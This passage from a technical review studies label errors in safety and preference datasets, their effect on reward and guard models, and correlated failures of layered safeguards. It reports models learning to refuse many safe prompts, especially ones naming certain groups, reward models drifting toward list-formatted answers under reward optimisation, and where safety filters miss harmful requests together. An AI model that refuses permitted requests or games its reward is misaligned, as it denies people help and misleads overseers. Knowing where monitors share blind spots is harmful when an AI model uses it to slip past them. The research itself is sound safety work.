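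The reward models lost confidence before they lost much accuracy, as expected from the arithmetic. Their probabilities moved towards 0.5 sooner on HH-RLHF and on a dataset of Chatbot Arena votes than on the other two datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* suggests that HH-RLHF may already have had more errors. If 15% of its labels were already wrong, flipping another 30% at random would bring the total to 36%, because some flips would correct existing errors. But HH-RLHF also has many pairs with very similar responses, and a well-trained model should be unsure about those even if every label is right.

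Losing confidence can make a reward model better calibrated. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped, because the model had been overconfident. In RLHF, however, smaller differences between scores also weaken the signal that changes the chat model's behaviour.

That may help explain why chat quality suffers more than accuracy on pairs. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, its win rate rose from 17.1% before preference training to 32.1% after it. With 20% of the labels flipped, it reached 25.1%, so the flipped labels erased nearly half of the improvement.

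Cho and colleagues also compared random flips with systematic ones. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with DPO. In one version, they chose which labels to flip by response length, which created a bias towards shorter answers. The table shows how often the trained model agreed with the test labels.

| Share of training pairs flipped | Random flips | Flips based on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
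| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered the score by one point, while flipping 10% based on response length lowered it by almost twelve. This is the clearest direct evidence that which labels are wrong can matter more than how many. The larger drop is surprising, since 90% of the labels hadn't changed. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the words in a response, so long responses can change the margin a lot, and "prefer the shorter answer" may be a very easy rule for a model to learn.

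Guard models also perform well despite random label errors. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a guard model with 395 million parameters on the GuardReasoner collection, which draws on WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and Aegis. Its average F1 was 83.0 when trained on the original labels, 82.2 with 10% of them flipped, 81.5 with 20% and 80.6 with 30%. The score of a smaller model with a different design fell faster, from 80.0 to 75.4.

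The guard probably owes much of its tolerance for wrong labels to having more training data than it needed. Na also trained it on a quarter of the examples and got an F1 of 81.4. With 20% of the labels flipped, the score was almost the same, at 81.5. By the rule for weak preferences, that flip rate leaves about as much information as 36% of the data. A developer with little data shouldn't expect the same tolerance.

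Wrong labels can also cause a practical problem that F1 doesn't show. With 30% of labels flipped at random, a guard that fits the data gives even an obviously harmful text only about a 0.7 probability of being harmful. The guard still flags the text at the usual threshold of 0.5, but a company that blocks only above 0.9 to avoid annoying its users would block almost nothing until it lowered the threshold.

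Real annotators' mistakes usually depend on the content they are labeling, so these flips, made regardless of content, are less realistic than Na's term "realistic label noise" suggests. Several of the test sets come from the same datasets as the training examples, so they may share any systematic mistakes.

### Training on repaired labels

Flipping labels at random shows what random errors do, but the errors already in a dataset may be different. In July 2026, Song and colleagues tracked some of these existing errors through training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on HH-RLHF with DPO for one pass, then compared the 3,869 usable pairs whose flaws Gemini had confirmed to a set of clean pairs. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward margin favours the recorded choice, reached 71% on the clean pairs but stayed at about 41% on the flawed ones.

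Agreement below 50% with the flawed labels means that the model mostly learned the opposite of them. After 1,200 steps, the average loss was 0.955 on the flawed pairs and 0.543 on the clean ones. A pair has a gradient weight of 0.62 at the higher loss and 0.42 at the lower. Each flawed pair therefore tended to influence training more than a clean pair did, but the many clean pairs together outweighed the flawed ones.

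The conflict was already present at step 100, when the model did about equally well on flawed and clean pairs. Fitting a flawed pair at that point would have opposed the direction of the next 500 steps in 56.7% of cases, compared with 44.9% for pairs that the audit had flagged but Gemini had cleared, and 37.0% for clean pairs. The flawed pairs were therefore not just difficult examples.

Part of this result comes from how Song and colleagues chose the pairs. Qwen3.5-9B had also flagged them, by picking out labels that clashed with its own predictions, so training was likely to leave many of those predictions unchanged. The selection can't explain the whole result, because the model did learn the pairs that Gemini cleared. But an audit that looks for labels at odds with similar examples will mainly find errors that those examples would override in training anyway, and miss the errors that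 similar examples share, which a model learns.

Song and colleagues then retrained the model from scratch on several cleaned versions of the data. In the repaired version, they swapped the labels on 2,890 pairs and deleted 974 in which both responses were faulty. The table shows accuracy on all test pairs and on 142 test pairs whose labels the audit had corrected.

| Training data | All 8,535 test pairs, original labels | 142 corrected test pairs |
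|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| Flagged pairs deleted without checking | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Repaired | 68.96% | 70.42% |

Repairing the data raised overall accuracy by about 0.5 points. On the 142 corrected test pairs, deleting the flagged pairs produced the largest gain, 3.5 points, or five more correct answers. The repaired version got two more correct. These differences are small and each row comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the cleaned versions could easily be due to chance.

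A further experiment gives somewhat better evidence for repair. Song and colleagues took a model trained for 1,000 of its 1,254 steps and completed the training five times on the original data and five times on the repaired data. All five runs on repaired data scored higher on the corrected test pairs than any run on the original data, and the average difference was 3.6 points. Because the runs shared their first 1,000 steps, they probably varied less than ten separately trained models would have.

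The first row of the table shows that the model trained on uncorrected data still chose the better response on 69% of the corrected test pairs, about the same as its accuracy elsewhere. Errors of this kind therefore seem to do little damage. The audit probably found only about a sixth of the errors, so the experiment can't show what correcting all of them would do.

### Guard models trained on cleaned labels

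In 2023, Zhu and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, as safety classifiers on original labels and on labels corrected by their program. They tested both versions on examples where the original and corrected labels agreed:

| Dataset | BERT, original labels | BERT, cleaned labels | GPT-2, original labels | GPT-2, cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 91.6% | 92.1% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
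| SafeRLHF | 90.2% | 91.3% | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| Anthropic red-teaming | 82.1% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness half | 48.0% | 63.2% | 52.2% | 61.5% |

Cleaning the labels improved scores by about a point or less on the first three datasets. On HH-RLHF, both classifiers did no better than chance before the cleaning. Zhu and colleagues had split its preference pairs into single conversations, and their program estimated that each conversation had about a 50% chance of either label, whatever its content, so more data would not have helped. Anyone training a guard model would do better to avoid the split than to repair the labels.

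*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) provides more recent evidence from a small guard trained on WildGuard's data and two other collections, before and after a cleaning step that used the model's loss to find suspect examples. The table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a guard ranks harmful texts above safe ones across thresholds.

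| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | Area before | Area after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.702 | 0.694 |
| ToxicChat | 0.492 | 0.589 | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| HarmBench | 0.846 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| WildGuard | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.899 | 0.931 |

After the clean-up, F1 rose on every test, but the guard's ranking of examples improved only on WildGuard's own test. On ToxicChat, F1 rose by almost ten points while the ranking became slightly worse. The clean-up seems to have shifted the guard's probabilities so that the standard threshold worked better, and choosing a new threshold might have produced much of the same gain without the clean-up. The improvement on WildGuard looks more real, although that test shares its source with some of the training data.

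Loss-based cleaning also keeps any wrong label that the guard model has learned to predict, and it can remove rare but correct examples.

### Inherited refusals

Models trained on HH-RLHF clearly learn some of its patterns. Chehbouni and colleagues tested the older models they had trained on the helpfulness half, the full dataset, and the version without the 50 identity terms. They used XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them. They generated 25 short responses to each prompt and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

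| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% | 26.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% | 28.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% | 22.2 |
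| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% | 36.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% | 37.9 |

Adding the harmlessness half taught all three models to refuse many more unsafe prompts, as intended, but also to refuse between 16% and 34% of the safe ones.

Refusal rates varied widely with the group named in the prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination, so that the versions of each prompt differed only in the group they named. GPT-2 large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe prompts that named African Americans and 88% of those that named Hispanic people, compared with 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

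A model can learn to refuse harmless questions about a group even if an auditor checks every label and finds none to fix. When a crowdworker asks for insults about a group, marking the refusal as "chosen" is correct. But if most conversations that mention the group are hostile, its name predicts that refusing is the right response, and a small model can learn to refuse whenever the name appears. The words "older" and "young" appear more often in ordinary requests for help, so this shortcut doesn't apply to them.

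The filtered dataset tests this explanation by removing the link between identity terms and refusal. Models trained on it refused fewer safe prompts for almost all the identity terms. The results on XSTest as a whole are less convincing. GPT-2 large refused fewer safe prompts after filtering, but also fewer unsafe ones, and the difference between the two hardly changed. Pythia did worse on both safe and unsafe prompts, and only OPT became slightly better at telling them apart. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, and the study had no version with the same number of pairs removed at random, so some of the drop in refusals may come from having less harmlessness data.

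Searching for phrases also can't distinguish refusals from confusion. GPT-2 large used the word "sorry" in 20% of its responses after full training, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone, but some of these were apologies for not understanding the question. The model learned this from its training data too, since the assistant fails to understand the user in many of HH-RLHF's chosen responses. Because the search counts these apologies as refusals, the refusal rates overstate how often the models declined for safety reasons. The method can work well when refusals follow a standard form. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) used a similar search on responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and a hand check of 67 refusals found this way turned up only four mistakes.

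Using old models with little or no safety training makes the cause clearer, but the size of the effect may not carry over to newer models, which understand context better and usually have more varied safety training data. The problem hasn't disappeared, though, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3 8B refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." But after adjusting for how often each group appears in toxic prompts, the paper found refusal gaps of at most 1.16% for Llama 3 8B and 2.16% for Teuken, a model built for European languages.

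These gaps are much smaller than the difference between 92% and 20%, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *Refusal Is Not Scored* also cautions that whether such gaps exist, and how large they are, depends on the model. Meta hasn't published Llama 3's safety data, so outsiders can't tell whether HH-RLHF contributed to the model's refusals.

### Errors in the real datasets

The tolerance and refusal experiments don't contradict each other, because they involve different patterns in the data. The practical effect of errors in the public datasets depends on which pattern they follow, and the evidence suggests a mixture. Song and colleagues' results fit scattered mistakes that the surrounding labels outweigh. But the doubtful labels aren't spread evenly. In HH-RLHF, 39% of the harmlessness labels and 21% of the helpfulness labels lacked support from most of Yeh and colleagues'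 reward models.

If those percentages were true error rates, a 90% preference would shrink to 73% in the helpfulness half and 59% in the harmlessness half. A model would still learn the right order on average in both. But with an average error rate of 39%, the rate could easily pass 50% on topics that confused the crowdworkers, and a model would learn the wrong order there. Finding such reversals would require error rates for each topic, which neither study measured.

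Systematic errors seem more worrying than random ones in BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. Detailed guidelines and a single labelling model make labels more consistent, which reduces random noise but also makes any mistaken rule easier for a model to learn.

### Training methods that allow for errors

Some researchers leave the labels alone and change the training method. PLC-DPO uses each pair's margin during training to estimate whether its label is right, flipped or too close to call. It then reinforces the recorded choice, reverses it or discourages a strong preference either way. In tests on a small Qwen model, *PLC-DPO* compared this method with five others by their win rate against ordinary DPO trained on unflipped labels:

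| Method | 5% of labels flipped | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 61.9% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 38.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 51.3% | 33.8% |
| γ-PO | 51.9% | 31.3% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 26.9% |

Four of the six methods lost much of their quality when labels were flipped at random, which is another reason not to assume that methods tolerate wrong labels. The test had only 80 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

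PLC-DPO's estimates are useful but rough. With 20% of labels flipped, it gave a flipped pair a higher flip score than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. *Learning Where It Matters* uses a rougher method, which gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall sharply when the model's parameters change slightly. At the same flip rate, 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weight fifth were flipped, compared with 17% in the highest-weight fifth.

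Both methods rely on the model's judgment, so they work best when a wrong label conflicts with that judgment. If the model makes the same mistake as the annotators, PLC-DPO will tend to treat the wrong label as right and reinforce it, a limitation that Cho, Ahn and Yun acknowledge. PLC-DPO could also reverse a correct label that conflicts with the model's judgment.

Correcting labels would not fix refusals that the model learned from correct labels. To fix those, developers need harmless prompts that mention the same groups, paired with helpful answers. WildGuardMix already includes similar examples with dangerous-sounding words.

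## Whether models trained on the same data make the same mistakes

A company that doesn't trust a single guard model can run two and block anything that either one flags. A harmful input then gets through only if both guards miss it. If each misses 10% of harmful inputs and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate when errors are correlated:

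$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates, and $r$ is the correlation between the guards' misses. With both miss rates at 10%, the formula becomes $0.01 + 0.09r$:

| Correlation $r$ | Both guards miss | Compared with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | the same |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 2.8 times as often |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.5 times as often |
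| 1 | 10% | 10 times as often |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second guard catches 45% of what the first misses, so it may be worth running. But a company that assumed the two guards' errors were independent would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than five.

Correlation can also be moderate when one guard's misses are all shared by the other. If one guard misses 10% of harmful inputs and the other misses 2%, $r$ can't exceed 0.43, even if the first guard misses every input that the second misses. The joint miss rate is therefore worth reporting alongside $r$.

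When two guards make the same errors, they block fewer harmless requests than when their errors are independent. If each guard wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests, two guards with independent errors block 19%, while two that flag the same requests block 10%.

### When everyone picks the most accurate option

Suppose another guard misses only 6% of harmful inputs. Running two copies of it still misses 6%, while the two guards that each miss 10% together miss less than that unless the correlation between their misses is above 0.56.

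Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a related result about hiring. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

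The result requires that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to human evaluators, regardless of which the other firm uses. Yet the firms would hire better people on average if both used human evaluators.

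The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. If both firms use the algorithm, each therefore does as well as it would if it alone switched to a human evaluator. By the second condition, a firm with a human evaluator does better when its rival uses one too, so both firms would do better if neither used the algorithm. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives each firm a definite reason to adopt it, but both still do worse than they would with human evaluators.

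*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. Results about hiring don't apply directly to guard models, which don't compete for candidates. But developers who each choose the best public dataset could similarly end up with guards that are good individually and less useful together.

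### Experiments with shared data and shared models

Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms use exactly the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied systems that share only some parts. Their "component-sharing hypothesis" is that systems with the same training data or base model will tend to fail the same people. They measured this with a homogenization ratio:

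$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ models fail})}{P(\text{model 1 fails}) \times \cdots \times P(\text{model } k \text{ fails})}$$

If two models fail independently, the ratio of their joint failure rate to the product of their individual failure rates is 1. For two guards that each miss 10% of cases, a correlation of 0.5 gives a ratio of 5.5. The maximum ratio is 10 for these guards but 2 for models that each fail half the time, so ratios from models with very different accuracy aren't directly comparable.

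The data-sharing experiments used records about people. German Credit has 1,000 credit contracts, and the researchers trained one model to predict whether a loan was good or bad and another to predict whether the amount was above 2,000. They trained three more models on ACS PUMS, US census data on 3.6 million people, to predict employment, income relative to the poverty line and health insurance. They used a third dataset, LSAC, as a further check.

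In the "fixed" version, all the models learned from data about the same people, while in the "disjoint" version each learned from a separate sample of the same size from the same source. Bommasani and colleagues ran both versions with logistic regression, support vector machines, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks, averaging over 25 runs for each training-set size.

Models trained on data about the same people generally failed together more often than models trained on data about different people. Their individual error rates were almost identical, so accuracy figures alone would not have shown the difference. The paper's summary calls the effect reliable, but in several cases the models trained on different people failed together just as often or more often. The difference also shrank as the training sets grew. In the census data, joint failures were more concentrated on particular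 individuals than on racial groups.

The experiment may understate how much sharing a safety dataset leads guard models to make the same mistakes. First, its models predicted different things, so even when they shared people's records they did not share labels, and a wrong label in one task could not affect another. Second, its disjoint samples came from the same source. By that standard, two guard models trained on separate halves of BeaverTails would have disjoint data, even though the same annotators labelled both halves under the same rules.

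Sharing a base model gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues trained image classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities. They trained some from scratch, made others by fine-tuning all of CLIP, a large image model, and made the rest by keeping CLIP unchanged and training only a simple classifier on its output. Under the hypothesis, the models trained from scratch should have had the fewest joint failures, but they had the most. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these models learned quirks of the celebrity photos, which CLIP's broader training helped the others avoid. Among the CLIP-based models, those that kept CLIP unchanged had more joint failures than the fine-tuned ones.

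In a similar test with the language model RoBERTa, keeping the model unchanged again led to the most homogeneous outcomes. Fine-tuning all its parameters and fine-tuning only 0.08% of them gave roughly equal results. This test compared failures by gender rather than by individual, because its four text datasets shared no examples.

### Getting different models from one dataset

Developers may be able to reduce the errors that models share without collecting separate datasets. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when several models trained on one dataset can fail together about as rarely as models trained on separate datasets. If each model has a 10% chance of being wrong on a given input, three models trained on independent datasets would all be wrong on it 0.1% of the time.

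Cohen and colleagues use a "replicable" learner. If the random choices made in training are held fixed, such a learner nearly always produces the same model from any new sample of the data. Its errors therefore depend mostly on the random choices and little on the sample, so retraining it on the same dataset with new random choices can produce nearly as much variety as collecting new data. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance that all the models fail on an input shrinks exponentially with the number of models. The rate depends on how replicable the learner is and how often a single model fails on that input.

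Retraining can't supply information the dataset lacks. If one case in 1,000 belongs to a rare group, a random dataset of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no examples from that group, and every model trained on it may then fail on such cases. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls to 0.7%. This calculation assumes the labels are correct, since more data doesn't fix a systematic labelling mistake.

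### Hard inputs and layered safeguards

Guards with nothing in common can still miss the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for every model. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for independently written software. If $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ are two guards' chances of missing input $x$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[a(x)]\,\mathbb{E}[b(x)] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(a(x), b(x)\big)$$

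Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over harmful inputs. The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one guard tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each guard misses 5% of easy inputs and 55% of hard ones. Each guard then misses 10% overall, but both miss 3.25%. Their misses have a correlation of 0.25 even without any shared training.

Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for correlation beyond this effect. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 100 harmful requests in three independent rounds. The safeguards were one guard model, two probes (small classifiers that read the chat model's internal activations), two text filters, an added system prompt, and a method that compares the chat model's answers across altered copies of a prompt.

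Two rounds with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.620, because the same requests tended to succeed each time. The 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. No pair was clearly above the 0.620 baseline, so these correlations alone are not good evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

The two probes, the only safeguards trained on the same data, had the highest correlation. It exceeded the baseline by only 0.026, less than the 0.094 range among the three estimates of that baseline. After the researchers accounted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation across the 15 pairs of safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The probes still had the highest correlation, 0.268. That could reflect their shared training data, but both also read activations from the same chat model.

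These results are limited evidence about guards trained on the same dataset, since the study included only one guard model. Its misses correlated little with those of other safeguards, mainly because it missed very little. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the baseline estimates ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too unstable for a useful comparison. Difficulty explained only 34% of the correlation there.

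The safeguards also overlapped in refusing harmless requests. When the seven were tested separately, at least one refused 60% of these requests, compared with the 81% expected if their refusals were independent. But running all seven together raised the rate to 83%, because the combination refused requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Combined refusal rates calculated from separate tests can therefore be wrong even when the calculation accounts for correlation.

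### Shared preference data with different base models

Reward models give more direct evidence about HH-RLHF. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a T5 language model at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same helpfulness pairs. At the largest size, all 25 reward models had similar validation accuracy, about 69%.

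Each reward model then picked the best of 16 new responses. At the largest size, two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy made the same choice 55% of the time, and two from different copies did so 44% of the time. Random choices would match about 6% of the time. Models trained on the same HH-RLHF data therefore still often disagreed, and even small differences in pretraining made them disagree more.

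Some mistakes still appeared across the models. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained chat models to earn high rewards, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% with three of the five reward models they examined, and with the average of all five. In the human data, lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses. The labels didn't favour lists, so the shared mistake came from how the reward models generalized to new responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors.

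In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the base model and the data separately. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on two preference datasets with identical settings, then had the models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships.

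The choice of dataset made little difference to this gap, but more data narrowed it. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. In a further test with Qwen, a third base model, gaps remained even after 100,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues measured preferences between words, so these results don't measure how often the models would miss the same harmful answer.

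Other comparisons also find that the base model has an effect. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models tend to favour text from their own base model, even when they are grouped by training data. Training data had an effect too, since models trained on Tulu preferences favoured Tulu's responses more. For guard models, *ThinkGuard* (2025) observes that Aegis Guard, which Nvidia built on Llama Guard, behaves much like that model, but it gives examples rather than a count of shared errors.

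In medical imaging, *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) found that models built on the same pretrained checkpoint failed on the same inputs more often than similarly sized models with different pretraining. Even some models trained from scratch had more correlated errors when they shared an architecture.

### Separating the possible causes

Companies that buy models from different developers can't assume the models will make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

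That measure doesn't work for guards, because two guards that both get a safe-or-unsafe label wrong always give the same answer. Studies of guards have to count how often both are wrong instead.

Shared errors can also make voting ineffective. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

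*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but couldn't separate the effect of overlapping training text from that of similar preference training. Some of the correlation may also come from forecasting itself. When an unlikely event happens, sensible forecasters will all have given it a low probability, so they all err in the same direction.

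For guard models, there are at least five possible causes:

| Shared cause | How it could produce the same mistake | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Both guards learn from the same mislabelled answers | The same texts with new human labels |
| Base model | Both guards misunderstand the same slang | The same data with different base models |
| Judging model | GPT-4 labels both training sets and makes the same mistake in each | New labels from people who can't see GPT-4's |
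| Taxonomy | Both guards learn to treat calls to protest as violence | Both datasets relabelled under one policy |
| Hard inputs | A vague request leaves its purpose unclear | Guards that share neither data nor a base model |

A wrong test label can make two models appear to share an error that neither made. If 5% of the test items labelled "harmful" are really harmless, two perfect guards will both appear to miss those items, and their measured errors will have a correlation of 1. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes reviewing 3,107 errors by an early version of a guard, removing those that came from wrong benchmark labels or policy disagreements, and using the rest to guide training.

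Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges overrate less accurate models, because the judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer themselves.

### An experiment to isolate shared data

No published study seems to have varied the dataset and the base model separately in guard models and measured how often the resulting guards make the same errors. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by training two base models from different companies on each of four separate samples of 15,000 labelled responses, two from BeaverTails and two from WildGuardMix. With three random seeds for each combination, they would train 24 guards. At four GPU-hours per guard and $3 per GPU-hour, training would cost $288.

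The test would need responses from a held-out source, newly labeled by people. It should leave out topics on which the two datasets' rules conflict, such as encouraging protests. The researchers would set each guard's threshold so that all the guards flag the same share of harmless responses, since a stricter guard would otherwise miss fewer harmful responses just by flagging more responses overall. Three labels each for 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless responses would cost $6,000 at 50 cents a label.

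These invented correlations illustrate how to read the results:

| Guards compared | If shared data matters most | If the base model matters most | If hard inputs matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sample, same base model | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Same sample, different base models | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Different datasets, same base model | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Different datasets, different base models | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

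The bottom row is the baseline, which includes the effects of hard inputs and any overlap in pretraining. If shared data raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 between two guards that each miss 10% of harmful responses, the joint miss rate would rise from 3.7% to 6.4%. On 2,000 harmful responses, joint misses would rise from 74 to 128, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On 200, they would rise from about 7 to 13, which could easily be chance.

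The separate samples from each dataset would help explain any effect. Random label errors differ between two samples of BeaverTails, but a mistaken labelling guideline affects both. If guards trained on separate samples make the same mistakes as often as guards trained on the same sample, the likely cause is the dataset's rules or the kind of text it contains, rather than particular mislabelled examples.

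Testing the labels would cost more. Researchers could have three people relabel a sample of 15,000 responses without seeing the original labels, for about $22,500, and then train new guards on the result. If the new guards shared fewer errors with guards trained on the original labels, the labels would probably be the cause. If the overlap stayed the same, the texts would be a better explanation.

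### Reasons the effect may be small

Developers often alter or dilute a shared dataset enough that it may have little effect on whether their models make the same mistakes. For ShieldGemma, Google relabelled HH-RLHF examples and mixed them into a much larger pool of its own data, and the Tulu 3 team replaced the responses in WildGuardMix. Random label errors shouldn't often cause shared mistakes either, because they tend to cancel out within each model. For these reasons, and because reward models trained on the same HH-RLHF pairs disagree with each other, a shared dataset alone is unlikely to push the correlation between models' errors close to 1.

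These changes don't make models' mistakes independent, though, because the reused prompts stay the same and base models from different companies already share many errors. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this overlap in errors grows as models improve.

Shared mistakes are most concerning for guards trained on the same texts and labels, such as WildGuard and Roblox Guard 1.0, which both used nearly all of WildGuardMix. Anyone who can run the two guards could count the harmful responses that both miss in a fresh, carefully labelled set, then repeat the count with each guard paired with one that has no known link to the dataset. This wouldn't separate the effect of the data from that of the base model, but it would help a company estimate how much protection a second guard adds.

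## What the datasets leave out and how guard models do on new data

A guard model learns little about subjects its training dataset doesn't cover, so two guards trained on the same dataset can do badly on the same subjects even if every label is correct. The four datasets have several gaps, and most follow from how and when their makers built them.

| Gap | How it arose | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
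| Little besides English | HH-RLHF's workers lived in the United States, and GPT-4 wrote most WildGuardMix prompts in English | BeaverTails took some questions from a Chinese collection but published them in English |
| Short exchanges | BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix pair one prompt with at most one response | HH-RLHF's conversations run to several turns |
| Responses from early models | The makers used what they had, often small models with little safety training | GPT-4 wrote some responses in WildGuardMix |
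| Few specialist subjects | People without professional training wrote or judged much of the data | PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix have categories for copyright |
| No actions by agents | All four datasets record only text | None |
| No reasoning traces | All four datasets came out before reasoning models were common | None |

Guard models were rarely trained on HH-RLHF's longer conversations. Llama Guard 1's training data, for example, included only the worker's opening message from each conversation. A guard trained on single exchanges gets no examples of conversations that are dangerous as a whole even though each message looks harmless.

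Agents, which are models that act through software, can cause harm that doesn't fit well into the four datasets' categories. Mo and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes emails without the user's permission, where the messages involved may contain nothing offensive or illegal. To cover such behaviour in their GuardZoo benchmark, they took 2,564 samples, about 8% of the total, from three separate datasets about agents.

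A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a request before it answers. Wu and colleagues compared eight earlier safety benchmarks, including BeaverTails and the WildGuardMix test split, and found that none had safety labels for reasoning traces. Their comparison also mistakenly lists the WildGuardMix test split as having no response labels.

### Why the matching test hides a gap

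A test split normally contains the same mixture of subjects as the training data. If $w_k$ is subject $k$'s share of the harmful test items and $R_k$ is the share of those items that the guard catches, its overall recall is

$$R = \sum_k w_k R_k$$

Suppose a guard model catches 30% of harmful requests about money laundering and 90% of all other harmful requests. If money laundering makes up 0.5% of the harmful test items, overall recall is 89.7%, and nobody will notice the problem. At a bank where money laundering makes up 40% of harmful requests, recall is 66%. A subject missing from the test has no effect on the score, however badly the guard handles it.

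Testing two guard models on each other's data can reveal weaknesses that tests on their own data miss. In the *ExpGuard* comparison, BeaverDam and WildGuard each beat the other on the dataset that had supplied its training examples. BeaverDam had an F1 of 89.9 on BeaverTails responses, compared with 84.1 for WildGuard. On WildGuardMix responses, WildGuard scored 75.8 and BeaverDam 63.4.

Raw scores on different tests are hard to compare. WildGuard's F1 was lower on its own test than on BeaverTails, partly because only about one in six responses in the WildGuardMix test is harmful. When harmful items are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms greatly reduces precision.

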